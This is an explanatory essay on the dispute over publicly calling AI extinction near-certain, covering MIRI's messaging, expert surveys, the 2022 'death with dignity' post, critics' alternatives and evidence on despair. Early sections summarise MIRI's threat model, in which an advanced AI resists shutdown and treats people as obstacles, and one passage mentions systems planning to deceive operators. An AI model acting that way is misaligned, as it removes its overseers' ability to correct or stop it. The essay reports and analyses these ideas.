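# Strategic and Psychological Costs of Publicly Declaring AI Doom Near-Certain

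## Who says AI doom is near-certain, and what critics object to

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that it will almost certainly kill everyone if the world stays on its present course. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Many others share the worry and want governments and companies to act on it, but think that calling doom near-certain does harm. The two sides disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how it affects people to hear from someone they take seriously that it is almost certain.

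### Superintelligence, alignment and the fear of extinction

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. Yudkowsky explained the idea in a 2023 interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, using chess programs as an example. Such a program may not find the perfect move, but a human who overrides its move will do worse. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over all of humanity in every field.

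Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. It is hard because engineers produce a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it rule by rule. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and engineers only partly understand how the final numbers produce its behaviour. A system that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently in situations its training did not cover.

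MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction for general readers, explains why MIRI expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. MIRI expects AI to surpass human ability soon after reaching it, because computer hardware is fast and developers can always add more. It also expects any system that can finish long, difficult projects to persistently pursue some outcome, working around obstacles as a chess program does. MIRI argues that current training can shape how a system behaves in tests, but gives developers no way to set or verify which outcome it will pursue once it is far more capable. Nearly any outcome is easier for a system to reach if it stays switched on and controls more resources. People who might switch it off, or who need those resources, would therefore be obstacles, and if the system greatly outmatched them, they would not get a second chance.

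Many experts don't accept every step of that argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be turned off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation. People who disagree about this will naturally give very different odds of disaster. About half the sample agreed that such drives will emerge, and 35% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. The "tool" group knew less of the safety literature. Across all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the point about staying switched on and gathering resources. Only about a tenth of the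 people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough.

### How unusual near-certainty is

A person's "p(doom)" is their stated probability that AI will cause a disaster, usually human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of its future for good. Here, a *near-certain doom claim* is a public statement that such a disaster is almost certain, usually 90% or more. A *pessimist* thinks disaster is almost certain on the present course, and a *moderate* takes the risk seriously but puts it well short of certainty.

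*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures that well-known people have given, some of which appear below.

| Person | Known as | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | co-founder of MIRI | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | AI safety researcher | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | philanthropy executive and writer on AI risk | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 46% |
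| Dario Amodei | chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | pioneer of deep learning | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | pioneer of deep learning | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | pioneer of deep learning | under 0.01% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The list relies partly on Wikipedia and on the campaign group PauseAI, and the people on it do not all mean the same thing by doom. Some also have no single settled figure. Hinton has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but as MIRI notes, he also said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Still, the list shows that people with similar expertise disagree across almost the whole range, and that very few of them are at the top of it.

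Surveys better show what ordinary researchers think. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

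The next round, in 2024, showed more concern. Grace's team questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. As Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now, which is plausible given how fast AI has advanced since, though it is a guess. Others object that the surveys exaggerate the risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The dispute matters little here, because if the surveys do exaggerate, near-certainty is even further from the usual opinion than it seems.

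The median estimates in more recent forecasts are also far from near-certainty. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of forecasters, answered questions about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, a milder event than extinction. In LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Most people who make a career of the subject are also far from certain. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a gathering of leaders in the field gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%, and nine said 70% or more.

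*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before anyone had spoken. They had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did, so the difference between the groups doesn't establish a trend. But it suggests that people who attend talks on AI extinction may be much more worried beforehand than the average researcher.

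People also sound the alarm at much lower probabilities. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video testimony in September 2026 and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda and Yudkowsky both think humanity is taking an unacceptable gamble, but their odds differ by a factor of about 170, since 10% is 1 to 9 and 95% is 19 to 1. Critics of near-certain doom claims object to the step from serious risk to near-certainty, and many of them are about as worried as Nanda.

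### MIRI's public message from 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. It spent much of the next two decades on technical research and on building a field around it. In December 2020 Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the research programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed".

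The public statements became much darker after that. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with Christiano and other researchers about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will develop. Yudkowsky wrote there that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He left open the possibility of a miracle, by which he meant that his picture of the problem could turn out to be wrong in some unforeseen way. In April 2022 he published the post that proposed "death with dignity" as a goal.

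The Bankless interview of February 2023 introduced this view to people who had never encountered it. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned a general episode on AI, starting with ChatGPT, but found during the conversation that they could not continue with that plan. In his introduction to the episode, Adams said their guest believed that humanity is about to build an AI that will destroy it, and that "there's really not much we can do to stop it". He compared hearing this to receiving a terminal diagnosis.

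That comparison fits only one of two claims which are easy to confuse. An *unconditional* doom claim has the form "we will almost surely die". A *conditional* one has the form "we will almost surely die if someone builds superintelligence with present methods", and it leaves a remedy, namely not building it. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker AI, the two are related by simple multiplication:

p(doom) = (chance that someone builds it) × (chance of catastrophe if they do)

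Suppose the second factor is 95%. If the chance that someone builds superintelligence is also 95%, p(doom) is about 90%. If a treaty cut the chance of building it to 40%, p(doom) would fall to 38%, even though nobody had learned anything new about alignment. So two people can agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and still differ widely in p(doom), because one has more faith in governments to prevent it. Readers usually cannot tell from the single figures in lists and headlines which factor explains such a difference.

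MIRI began to put more weight on the first factor during 2023. That March, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs in TIME magazine. MIRI had previously placed more hope in technical work because it thought an international agreement to halt would be so hard to reach. Over the year it grew even less hopeful about technical work, while the public and officials were more receptive to talk of extinction than it had expected. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide to.

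With the announcement, MIRI now had something to ask of its listeners, but it still considered policy efforts of this kind very unlikely to succeed. It chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

By 2025 the conditional version of the claim had become the most prominent. MIRI stated that its research leadership would put the likelihood of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term, and that a sufficiently aggressive response can avert the catastrophe. In September of that year Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The proposed remedy has also become more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of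 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and argues that halting the race requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

MIRI mainly changed its emphasis and added a concrete request, rather than replacing one claim with the other. Even in 2021 Yudkowsky allowed for a miracle, and the Bankless hosts did ask him whether anything could be done. A pessimist who now makes only the conditional claim but expects no treaty still has a very high p(doom), and an attentive listener can work that out. Whether this kind of change makes much difference to an audience can be tested.

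### What exactly critics object to

Complaints about "doomers" tend to mix several objections. A critic may think the estimated probability of doom is wrong, and that nothing known about AI justifies 95%. This is a disagreement about AI, and it would exist even if Yudkowsky had never published anything.

A critic may instead accept the number, or set it aside, and object that the message offers no remedy. This objection fairly describes what the Bankless hosts took from their interview, but it is much less fair to the 2025 book. It may be partly fair even there, because readers who think a worldwide halt will never happen may take the book's conditional claim as unconditional.

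Critics can also object to the attitude that the speaker recommends. Telling people that they will probably die does not determine whether they should fight, grieve, carry on with their lives or aim for a dignified failure, and many readers of the 2022 post objected more to its advice than to its forecast. Finally, critics can object to the publicity alone. Someone might hold all the pessimists' beliefs and still think it wiser to share them with colleagues than with podcast audiences, whereas MIRI regards candour as a good default.

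Evidence on one of these points often has little bearing on the others. For example, if frightening messages backfire when they come without a remedy, that is a strong objection to the 2023 interview but only a weak one to the book. The possible corrections also differ. Speakers can add a remedy or drop a piece of advice without misreporting their beliefs, but a pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 20% to sound reasonable is saying something they think is false.

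Critics allege four harms. Listeners may despair if they conclude that nothing can save them. Talented people may avoid or leave AI safety research because the field looks hopeless or strange. Those who stay may neglect work that would help if the problem is easier than the pessimists believe. Officials may dismiss the whole subject, including moderates' warnings, because its most prominent advocates predict extinction with a confidence that most AI researchers do not share.

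## The 2022 "death with dignity" post and the attitudes offered in its place

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that he had founded, with a title announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The post contains a forecast and advice on how to live with it. It drew more than 500 comments, and in many of them people attacked the advice while accepting the forecast or setting it aside.

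### What Yudkowsky claimed and proposed

The post's forecast of doom is unconditional. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He said MIRI had failed to solve it and knew it had failed, and he gave Christiano's proposals no chance of working in practice. He thought Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, might at best enable someone at an AI company to warn that a system was possibly planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do about it, nobody would know, and the managers would carry on because rivals were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

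Yudkowsky gave little argument for most of this and did not publish his long list of reasons until that June. Before then, readers who did not know his earlier work had little to go on except his word. The post prompted at least one critic to publicly question how much weight his views deserve. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that dramatic, confident beliefs about technology guided each stage of his career, and that the older ones turned out to be wrong.

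The advice starts from a problem of motivation. Yudkowsky pictured humanity's chance of survival as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at the bottom, and he placed humanity at the bottom. A project that doubles the chance of survival there still leaves it at about 0%, and few people will work hard for so small a gain.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, lists three ways people could respond to discouraging odds of survival. They could change their psychology so that terrible odds no longer discourage them, but few manage it. They could persuade themselves that the odds are better than they are, but a false belief tends to lead to others, because people draw further conclusions from it. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, and aim to improve humanity's odds, however slightly, instead of aiming for humanity to survive.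 The summary compares them to soldiers in a losing battle who resolve to fight to the last breath without expecting a miracle.

Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean progress towards this new goal. In his example, humanity dies with more dignity if someone warned the managers of the fatal project, and they found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead, than if no one warned them. Even a failed attempt to produce the warning adds some dignity. He said the same of MIRI's research, because it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

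He denied that any of this meant accepting death, since acceptance would not improve the odds. But he also said he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed closer to 50%.

### Counting in log odds

Partly as a joke, Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the base-2 logarithm of the odds gives the log odds in bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) says the conversion "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one. On this scale, going from 0.001% to 0.002% counts for about as much as going from 1% to 2%.

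One extra bit turns a chance *p* into 2*p* / (1 + *p*). The size of that step depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% | −1.2 | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

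When the starting chance is very low, one bit roughly doubles it. The gain in percentage points is largest at a starting chance of about 41% and shrinks above that.

Counting in bits makes some disagreements easier to handle. Christiano replied that he disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but liked this part. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. A spectacular research success might bring Christiano down to 10% and Yudkowsky only to 98%. The odds of survival would slightly more than double for both of them, so they would agree that the work was worth about one bit, even though the percentages make them seem to disagree about its value. They would still disagree about how many more bits humanity needs.

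Trying to maximise log odds can lead to bad choices, though. One commenter imagined a choice between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin flip that leads to either 0.1% or 1%. The coin flip is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its two outcomes average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 bits for the guaranteed option, so someone maximising average log odds would refuse it. Such a person might also avoid finding out how bad things are, because news that could either raise or lower their estimate of survival reduces the average log odds they expect.

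Yudkowsky answered that in the long run people should aim to raise the ordinary probability of survival. Maximizing bits is a short-term habit for people on the flat part of the curve, where useful steps change that probability too little to notice. Consistent with this, he wrote of his own effort that the times when the curve is steep matter more, which is true only if progress is measured in percentage points rather than bits. Measuring in bits is therefore mainly an aid to morale.

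### Where one more bit does the most good

The table assumes that people know where on the curve they are, and nobody does. Take someone who is 90% sure that survival stands at 0.1%, and gives the remaining 10% to a more hopeful view on which it stands at 30%. Their overall estimate is 3.1%. Now suppose that a project would add one bit whichever view is right:

- If the grim view is right, the project adds 0.1 percentage points. Weighted by 90%, that is 0.09 points.
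- If the hopeful view is right, it adds 16.2 points. Weighted by 10%, that is 1.62 points.

About 95% of the expected gain comes from the case that this person thinks is probably false.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the chance of survival on the hopeful view is only 3%, that view still accounts for about three quarters of the gain. If the chance stays at 30% but the person gives the hopeful view only a 1% chance of being right, that view accounts for 62%. The grim view accounts for at least half the gain only if the person is more than 99.4% sure of it.

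The comparison is more useful because real projects rarely help equally in both cases. In the original example, a project that helps only if the grim view is right would have to add more than four bits to match one bit from a project that helps only if the hopeful view is right. So even a convinced pessimist has a strong reason to support work that pays off if the pessimism is mistaken.

Another commenter thought that counting in bits removes this reason, because a bit counts the same wherever humanity is on the curve. That is correct if people calculate the bits separately for each view and then average them, which gives the grim view 90% of the weight. But if they first combine the two views into one overall chance and then take the log odds, any project that raises the chance also raises the log odds, and the hopeful case dominates again. The second method is the sensible one because it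 avoids the coin-flip problem.

Yudkowsky anticipated a cruder version of this argument. An imaginary questioner in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, because everyone dies otherwise. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason this way never stop at one convenient assumption. They set aside each unpleasant fact on the same grounds, and soon they are planning for a world unlike the real one. He added that schemes in a new and unforgiving field succeed far less often than their apparent odds suggest, and that one that looks 40% likely to work has no real chance. Such schemes also tend to do damage and draw resources away from better work.

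The same numbers support the point about piling up assumptions. Someone who starts from the 10% case and adds two more assumptions, each with a 10% chance, is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being real. Even if the chance of survival in that world is 30%, one bit adds less than a fifth of what it adds in the grim case. It is therefore usually a mistake to plan for three hopeful possibilities at once, even though planning for one can be wise.

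His warning is weaker against someone who gives both views their proper weight, because that person has assumed nothing false. It does give them a reason to doubt their 30%, but as the 3% version shows, they could cut it tenfold and still find most of the gain in the hopeful case. Yudkowsky's advice relies on something similar, because it is meant to leave people ready to use the miracle he still allowed for. He and the hedger both expect success to come mostly from the pessimist being wrong, but they disagree about whether anyone can usefully guess in advance how that would happen.

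Daniel Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for a secular winter solstice gathering, makes a related distinction. A person's best model of AI may imply very poor odds, but their overall estimate should also allow for the model being wrong. In the example above, the model's figure is 0.1% and the overall estimate is 3.1%. Confusing the two makes a forecast sound far more hopeless than the forecaster's beliefs justify.

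Speyer also asks what would follow if the overall odds were tiny. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens some unimaginable harm. The threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm seems to make paying worthwhile. Critics sometimes accuse AI safety advocates of reasoning this way, and the usual reply is that the danger isn't improbable. But the same problem arises if the chance of preventing the disaster is tiny, because then only the enormous value of the future justifies the effort. The chance would have to be very small for this to matter. Wearing a seat belt on a short drive is sensible even though Speyer puts the risk of a serious crash at about one in a hundred million.

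### The warning against rash acts

People who think everyone is about to die may conclude that nothing is off limits. Yudkowsky spent much of the post trying to prevent this. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because onlookers would associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves, and that association would do harm if a real opportunity appeared. He also rejected lying to keep people calm or to raise money, partly because good people who lie lose the ability to coordinate.

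He argued more generally that extreme acts do not work. Someone who robs a bank to help the poor has usually overlooked most of what happens next, and he thought people prone to such oversights should stop reasoning from consequences and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price of failure," because he thought breaking one's principles would not save the world. If it would, he allowed, whether to break them might be a hard question.

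A commenter soon tested this by suggesting last-ditch strategies, including using propaganda to turn AI developers into a cartel, shunning researchers who make AI more capable, and halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely. Yudkowsky asked how likely any of these were to work, and whether the world would survive even if they gained it three or six more years. He thought the plan amounted to doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway.

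Less than a year later he was calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He was openly asking governments to act, while the commenter wanted propaganda with "no holds barred", but both proposals aimed to gain time through great sacrifices and were unlikely to succeed. People who follow a rule against desperate schemes must still decide which schemes are desperate, and pessimists will not always agree.

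### The joke and Bensinger's clarification

At the end of the post, the imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then adds that it may be a preview of what he will need to say later if things become that desperate. When the questioner asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. Shortly before this exchange, he had said he wanted to leave an easy way out for people who might panic.

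The way out also confused readers who did not want it. Several could not tell whether "0%" meant one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. One argued that claiming to be joking about something you believe is a lie. Yudkowsky replied that lies are meant to deceive, and that nobody is deceived by a man who says he is a teapot. This assumes that readers knew which parts to discount. Speyer studied the passage for a while and still did not know how far Yudkowsky endorsed it. Other readers found the post deeply distressing.

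Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed. He wrote that the post's title and last answer were jokes, that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view apart from loose phrases such as "0%", and that Yudkowsky had found the framing motivating. The title puzzled Bensinger himself, since neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy, and he had complained about it before publication.

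He then went through what MIRI's "new strategy" might mean. He said that much of the research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, but that not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. He also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and was willing to become more hopeful if the situation improved.

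For this last point Bensinger cited a small survey he had run about a year earlier. Five MIRI researchers gave probabilities of doom of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, with a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. Five answers cannot establish what the whole staff thought, and Bensinger noted that the sample might lean either way, but they do show that some people at MIRI were well short of near-certainty. Anyone who read the title as an official announcement would have thought the opposite.

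The pessimism was also older than it appeared. According to Bensinger, the Financial Times reported in 2014 that Soares gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important figures in the field seemed cooperative and well informed, but later changed his mind again.

MIRI's later turn to policy work supports Bensinger's denial that it had given up. But in the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no research direction promising enough to take up themselves, and Bensinger acknowledged that they were less sure than before which actions would help most.

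### Refusing the frame

The best-known reply came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU and began "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU did not dispute the odds, but argued that whatever they were, adopting "dignity" as a goal was emotionally the same as giving up, and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a future they actually wanted. AI_WAIFU also did not want to look back, after surviving, on having settled for dignity.

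Bensinger quoted the reply with approval and said that he too was still working to win. He took the reply as a claim about psychology that could be right for some people but not others. He thought that rejecting the "death with dignity" frame risks losing sight of reality, while accepting it risks losing motivation, so people should try both and keep whichever works for them.

Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post. This would keep Yudkowsky's forecast, unit of measurement and warnings, so it is a useful test of what people disliked. If the post would have been fine with that change, the word "dignity" caused the harm.

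### "Play to your outs"

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) developed this kind of objection most fully. Ladish, who also works on AI risk, took the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering after a friend, Eli Rose, brought it up in conversation. An "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. When a player is far enough behind, limiting the damage only delays defeat, so it is better to ask which draws could still bring a win, however unlikely, and to play so as to benefit if one comes.

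Ladish thought playing to one's outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's. Both involve maximising the log odds of survival, being honest about how low those odds are, and not betting everything on a convenient assumption. Since the outs for AI aren't known in advance, as they are in a card game, playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for them, whether in alignment research, recruiting talented people or policies that slow the race between companies.

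Ladish objected to what the words "dying with dignity" bring to mind, which he found depressing. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. It ordinarily means accepting death and no longer fighting it, and a technical definition halfway through a post doesn't remove that meaning. A good Magic player knows that most possible games end in defeat but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish wanted to keep that kind of hope and thought it compatible with an accurate view of the odds.

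He was very confident that Yudkowsky's wording was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that his own wording suited people like him, and not very confident that it was better for everyone. His evidence was mostly his own reaction, plus a comment from one leading researcher that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of every plan was sapping their motivation.

Joe Collman pointed out that Magic players know what is in their deck, whereas in real life nobody knows all the outs. People pursuing one out may ruin others they haven't noticed. This can happen even if they don't believe theirs is the only solution, because they may forget to ask what else could work. Another commenter added that if one of the outs is "things turn out less bad than I expect", ordinary sensible play may beat any gamble on a particular card.

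Some also worried that the slogan encourages reckless plans. In a card game, a narrow win is always better than a loss, so a losing player can risk everything. Outside the game, one commenter observed, a drastic act might be worth a great deal of suffering if it improved humanity's odds by two percentage points, but not if it improved them by only 0.02. A person who thinks only about outs may never weigh the benefit against the suffering. Others expected that a hundred people playing to different outs would get in one another's way.

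Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that he worried more about having too few good plans than too many dangerous ones. Collman agreed that the post would probably help most readers, but argued that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves alignment, so it would not take many readers going wrong to outweigh the benefit. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

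One defender of Yudkowsky's wording argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified when they can't tell which is likelier to save anyone. If both plans seem to leave the chance of survival at about 0%, comparing the odds doesn't help them choose, but one may still be clearly saner and more careful. He compared this to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are, which makes it easier to fix whatever turns up. This is probably the best argument for "dignity", but it assumes that the plans people find more dignified are also more likely to help, which nobody has tested.

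Another defender thought that people who had already faced the likelihood of death would cope better in a crisis than those who had avoided thinking about it. A third commenter, who broadly liked Ladish's post, found both attitudes useful at different times. A period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 had been important for them, but they did not want to stay in that mood all the time while trying to work. They suggested that people first absorb Yudkowsky's warnings against self-deception and unethical acts, and then use "play to your outs" from day to day.

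## Whether the message causes despair

Critics who say that near-certain doom claims cause despair have in mind a listener who hears from a trusted speaker that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, believes it, sees nothing that anyone could do, and becomes depressed, withdraws from ordinary life or does something reckless. But some listeners doubt the speaker, some think a treaty or a research project might still work, and some grieve for a while and recover. The size of the audience therefore gives little idea of how many people the message has hurt.

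### LeCun and Chollet on helplessness

The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as writing that "pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". LeCun said fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, but argued that prophecies of doom persuade most listeners that there are none to find.

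LeCun also complained that a small number of radicals with rich, terrified donors had great influence over policymakers. This seems to conflict with the claim that pessimists give up, but a few leaders may campaign energetically while a much larger audience, with no access to politicians or laboratories, feels powerless. If so, the good spirits of well-known pessimists are poor evidence of how their audience feels.

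François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. He had also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to bring limitless abundance. He gave no numbers for either group.

The retirement example shows why near-certainty matters. If someone puts the chance of doom before they retire at *p*, then ignoring other causes of death, they have a 1 − *p* chance of living to spend their savings. At 10%, they should save almost as before. At 95%, each pound saved is worth a twentieth as much to them, and spending it now is a fairly reasonable choice. People can make that choice cheerfully, so it is weak evidence of despair. But if the forecast is wrong, believing it will leave them poor in old age.

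### Valentine's account of a fear that feeds itself

A more detailed version of the charge comes from inside the community. A man who writes as Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning, in 2012. He later concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and in 2022 he published a LessWrong essay, "Here's the Exit", for readers who wanted to stop.

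In his account, the cycle starts with emotional pain that may have nothing to do with AI. Thinking hard about a distant catastrophe distracts from the pain. But the thoughts are frightening, so the body prepares for an attack. The person tries to relieve the alarm by thinking harder about AI, and finds more reasons for alarm. People in this state swing between frantic activity and collapse, and they frighten one another. At CFAR, Valentine felt that even how the workshops dealt with their rubbish might affect whether humanity survived. At other times he despaired, and in 2015 and 2016 he became severely depressed.

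Valentine did not deny that AI is dangerous, but he argued that a pounding heart is useful only when survival depends on what someone does in the next few minutes. He advised readers to notice the fear in their bodies, a little at a time, instead of trying to think their way out of it.

One commenter objected by describing a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days behind a door locked with a five-digit code. Trying every code at one per second takes almost 28 hours, so the prisoner has good reason to start at once, although no single minute is decisive. Another commenter replied that this task calls for patience and concentration, which panic would only disrupt.

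Other readers said they thought AI would probably kill everyone but did not recognise themselves in the essay at all. Valentine expected people caught in the cycle to argue back, so an objection from someone he had misjudged would look the same as a symptom. One reader also thought it wrong to make people master their fear before they start work, since most of the good work in history came from people who had only partly done so. Valentine replied that he meant one specific pattern of fear, but he did think people caught in it could do almost nothing useful about AI.

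If Valentine is right, his essay only partly supports the case against the pessimists, because the pain comes before the fear of AI and another catastrophe might serve the same purpose. One commenter knew two people who seemed to use fear for the environment this way, which kept them from treating their anxiety as an illness. A gentler message about AI would then leave the underlying trouble in place. But Valentine also thought that the darker tone of 2022 had made the cycle more intense, and that this was too much for some people. In a later essay, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he again asked readers to handle the feeling of doom differently without ignoring the real problem.

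### Accounts of distress and the guides that followed

The most direct evidence is people's accounts of their own distress. One reader of the "death with dignity" post wrote that it had brought them to tears, and suggested that MIRI's supporters could help by offering guidance on mental health. The same reader guessed that 10–40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by such thoughts, but admitted knowing little about their state of mind.

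Some readers of Valentine's essay described worse experiences. One had been "spiraling" in 2018 and thought it could easily have been fatal. Another had come to the community at a vulnerable time and suffered serious clinical distress that centered on its ideas. This reader did not blame the community for the distress, but thought some of the ideas could trigger a psychotic breakdown in someone already in agony.

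The Decoder also quotes messages from the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. One person described "months of grief" and another six months of panic "to save my family". A third had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. An X user who regards these people as victims of a "malicious ideology" picked out the messages, so they are probably among the worst on the server. The people who wrote them were clearly suffering, but they had also joined a campaign, whereas LeCun's account would suggest that they had simply given up.

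Within weeks of the 2022 post, people in the community were writing guides to coping with it. Ruby, a LessWrong contributor, advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid acting rashly or alone. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected this and many similar pieces in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and warned that conversations about doom can make existing mental illness worse. By 2025 Ruby had a small daughter and did not know whether she would live to be a teenager. Ruby wrote a longer guide that year because the first had not fully answered the "crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone.

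People usually write such guides because they or their friends need them, so the guides are good evidence that the distress was real and fairly common in this small community. But neither the guides nor the personal accounts show what share of readers were distressed. Estimating that share from the comments would require knowing how many people read the post. Even then, the estimate could be off in either direction, because readers who weren't much affected had little reason to comment, and some of the worst affected may have stopped reading the forum.

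### Separating the message from the news

Even a reliable rate of distress among people who had heard the message would not show how much of that distress the message had caused. Some would have been distressed anyway, because they had followed the arguments themselves or watched AI improve. Ruby lists three events that made many people gloomier in April 2022: the "death with dignity" post, Google's announcement of its language model PaLM, and OpenAI's release of the image generator DALL-E 2. Someone who became depressed that month might have been reacting to any of them. When Scammell and DivineMango updated their collection a year later, they said the past year's leaps in AI had made it more important than ever.

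Some of the distress also predates the post. Valentine's worst period came six years before it, and the reader who spiralled in 2018 did so four years before it. This kind of breakdown can therefore happen without claims that doom is near-certain, though such claims may make it more common.

Depression can also lead people to believe that doom is near-certain. Ruby observes that predicting doom can make people depressed, and that depressed people make gloomier predictions about everything. If so, a survey that found more depression among believers would not show whether the belief caused the depression or resulted from it.

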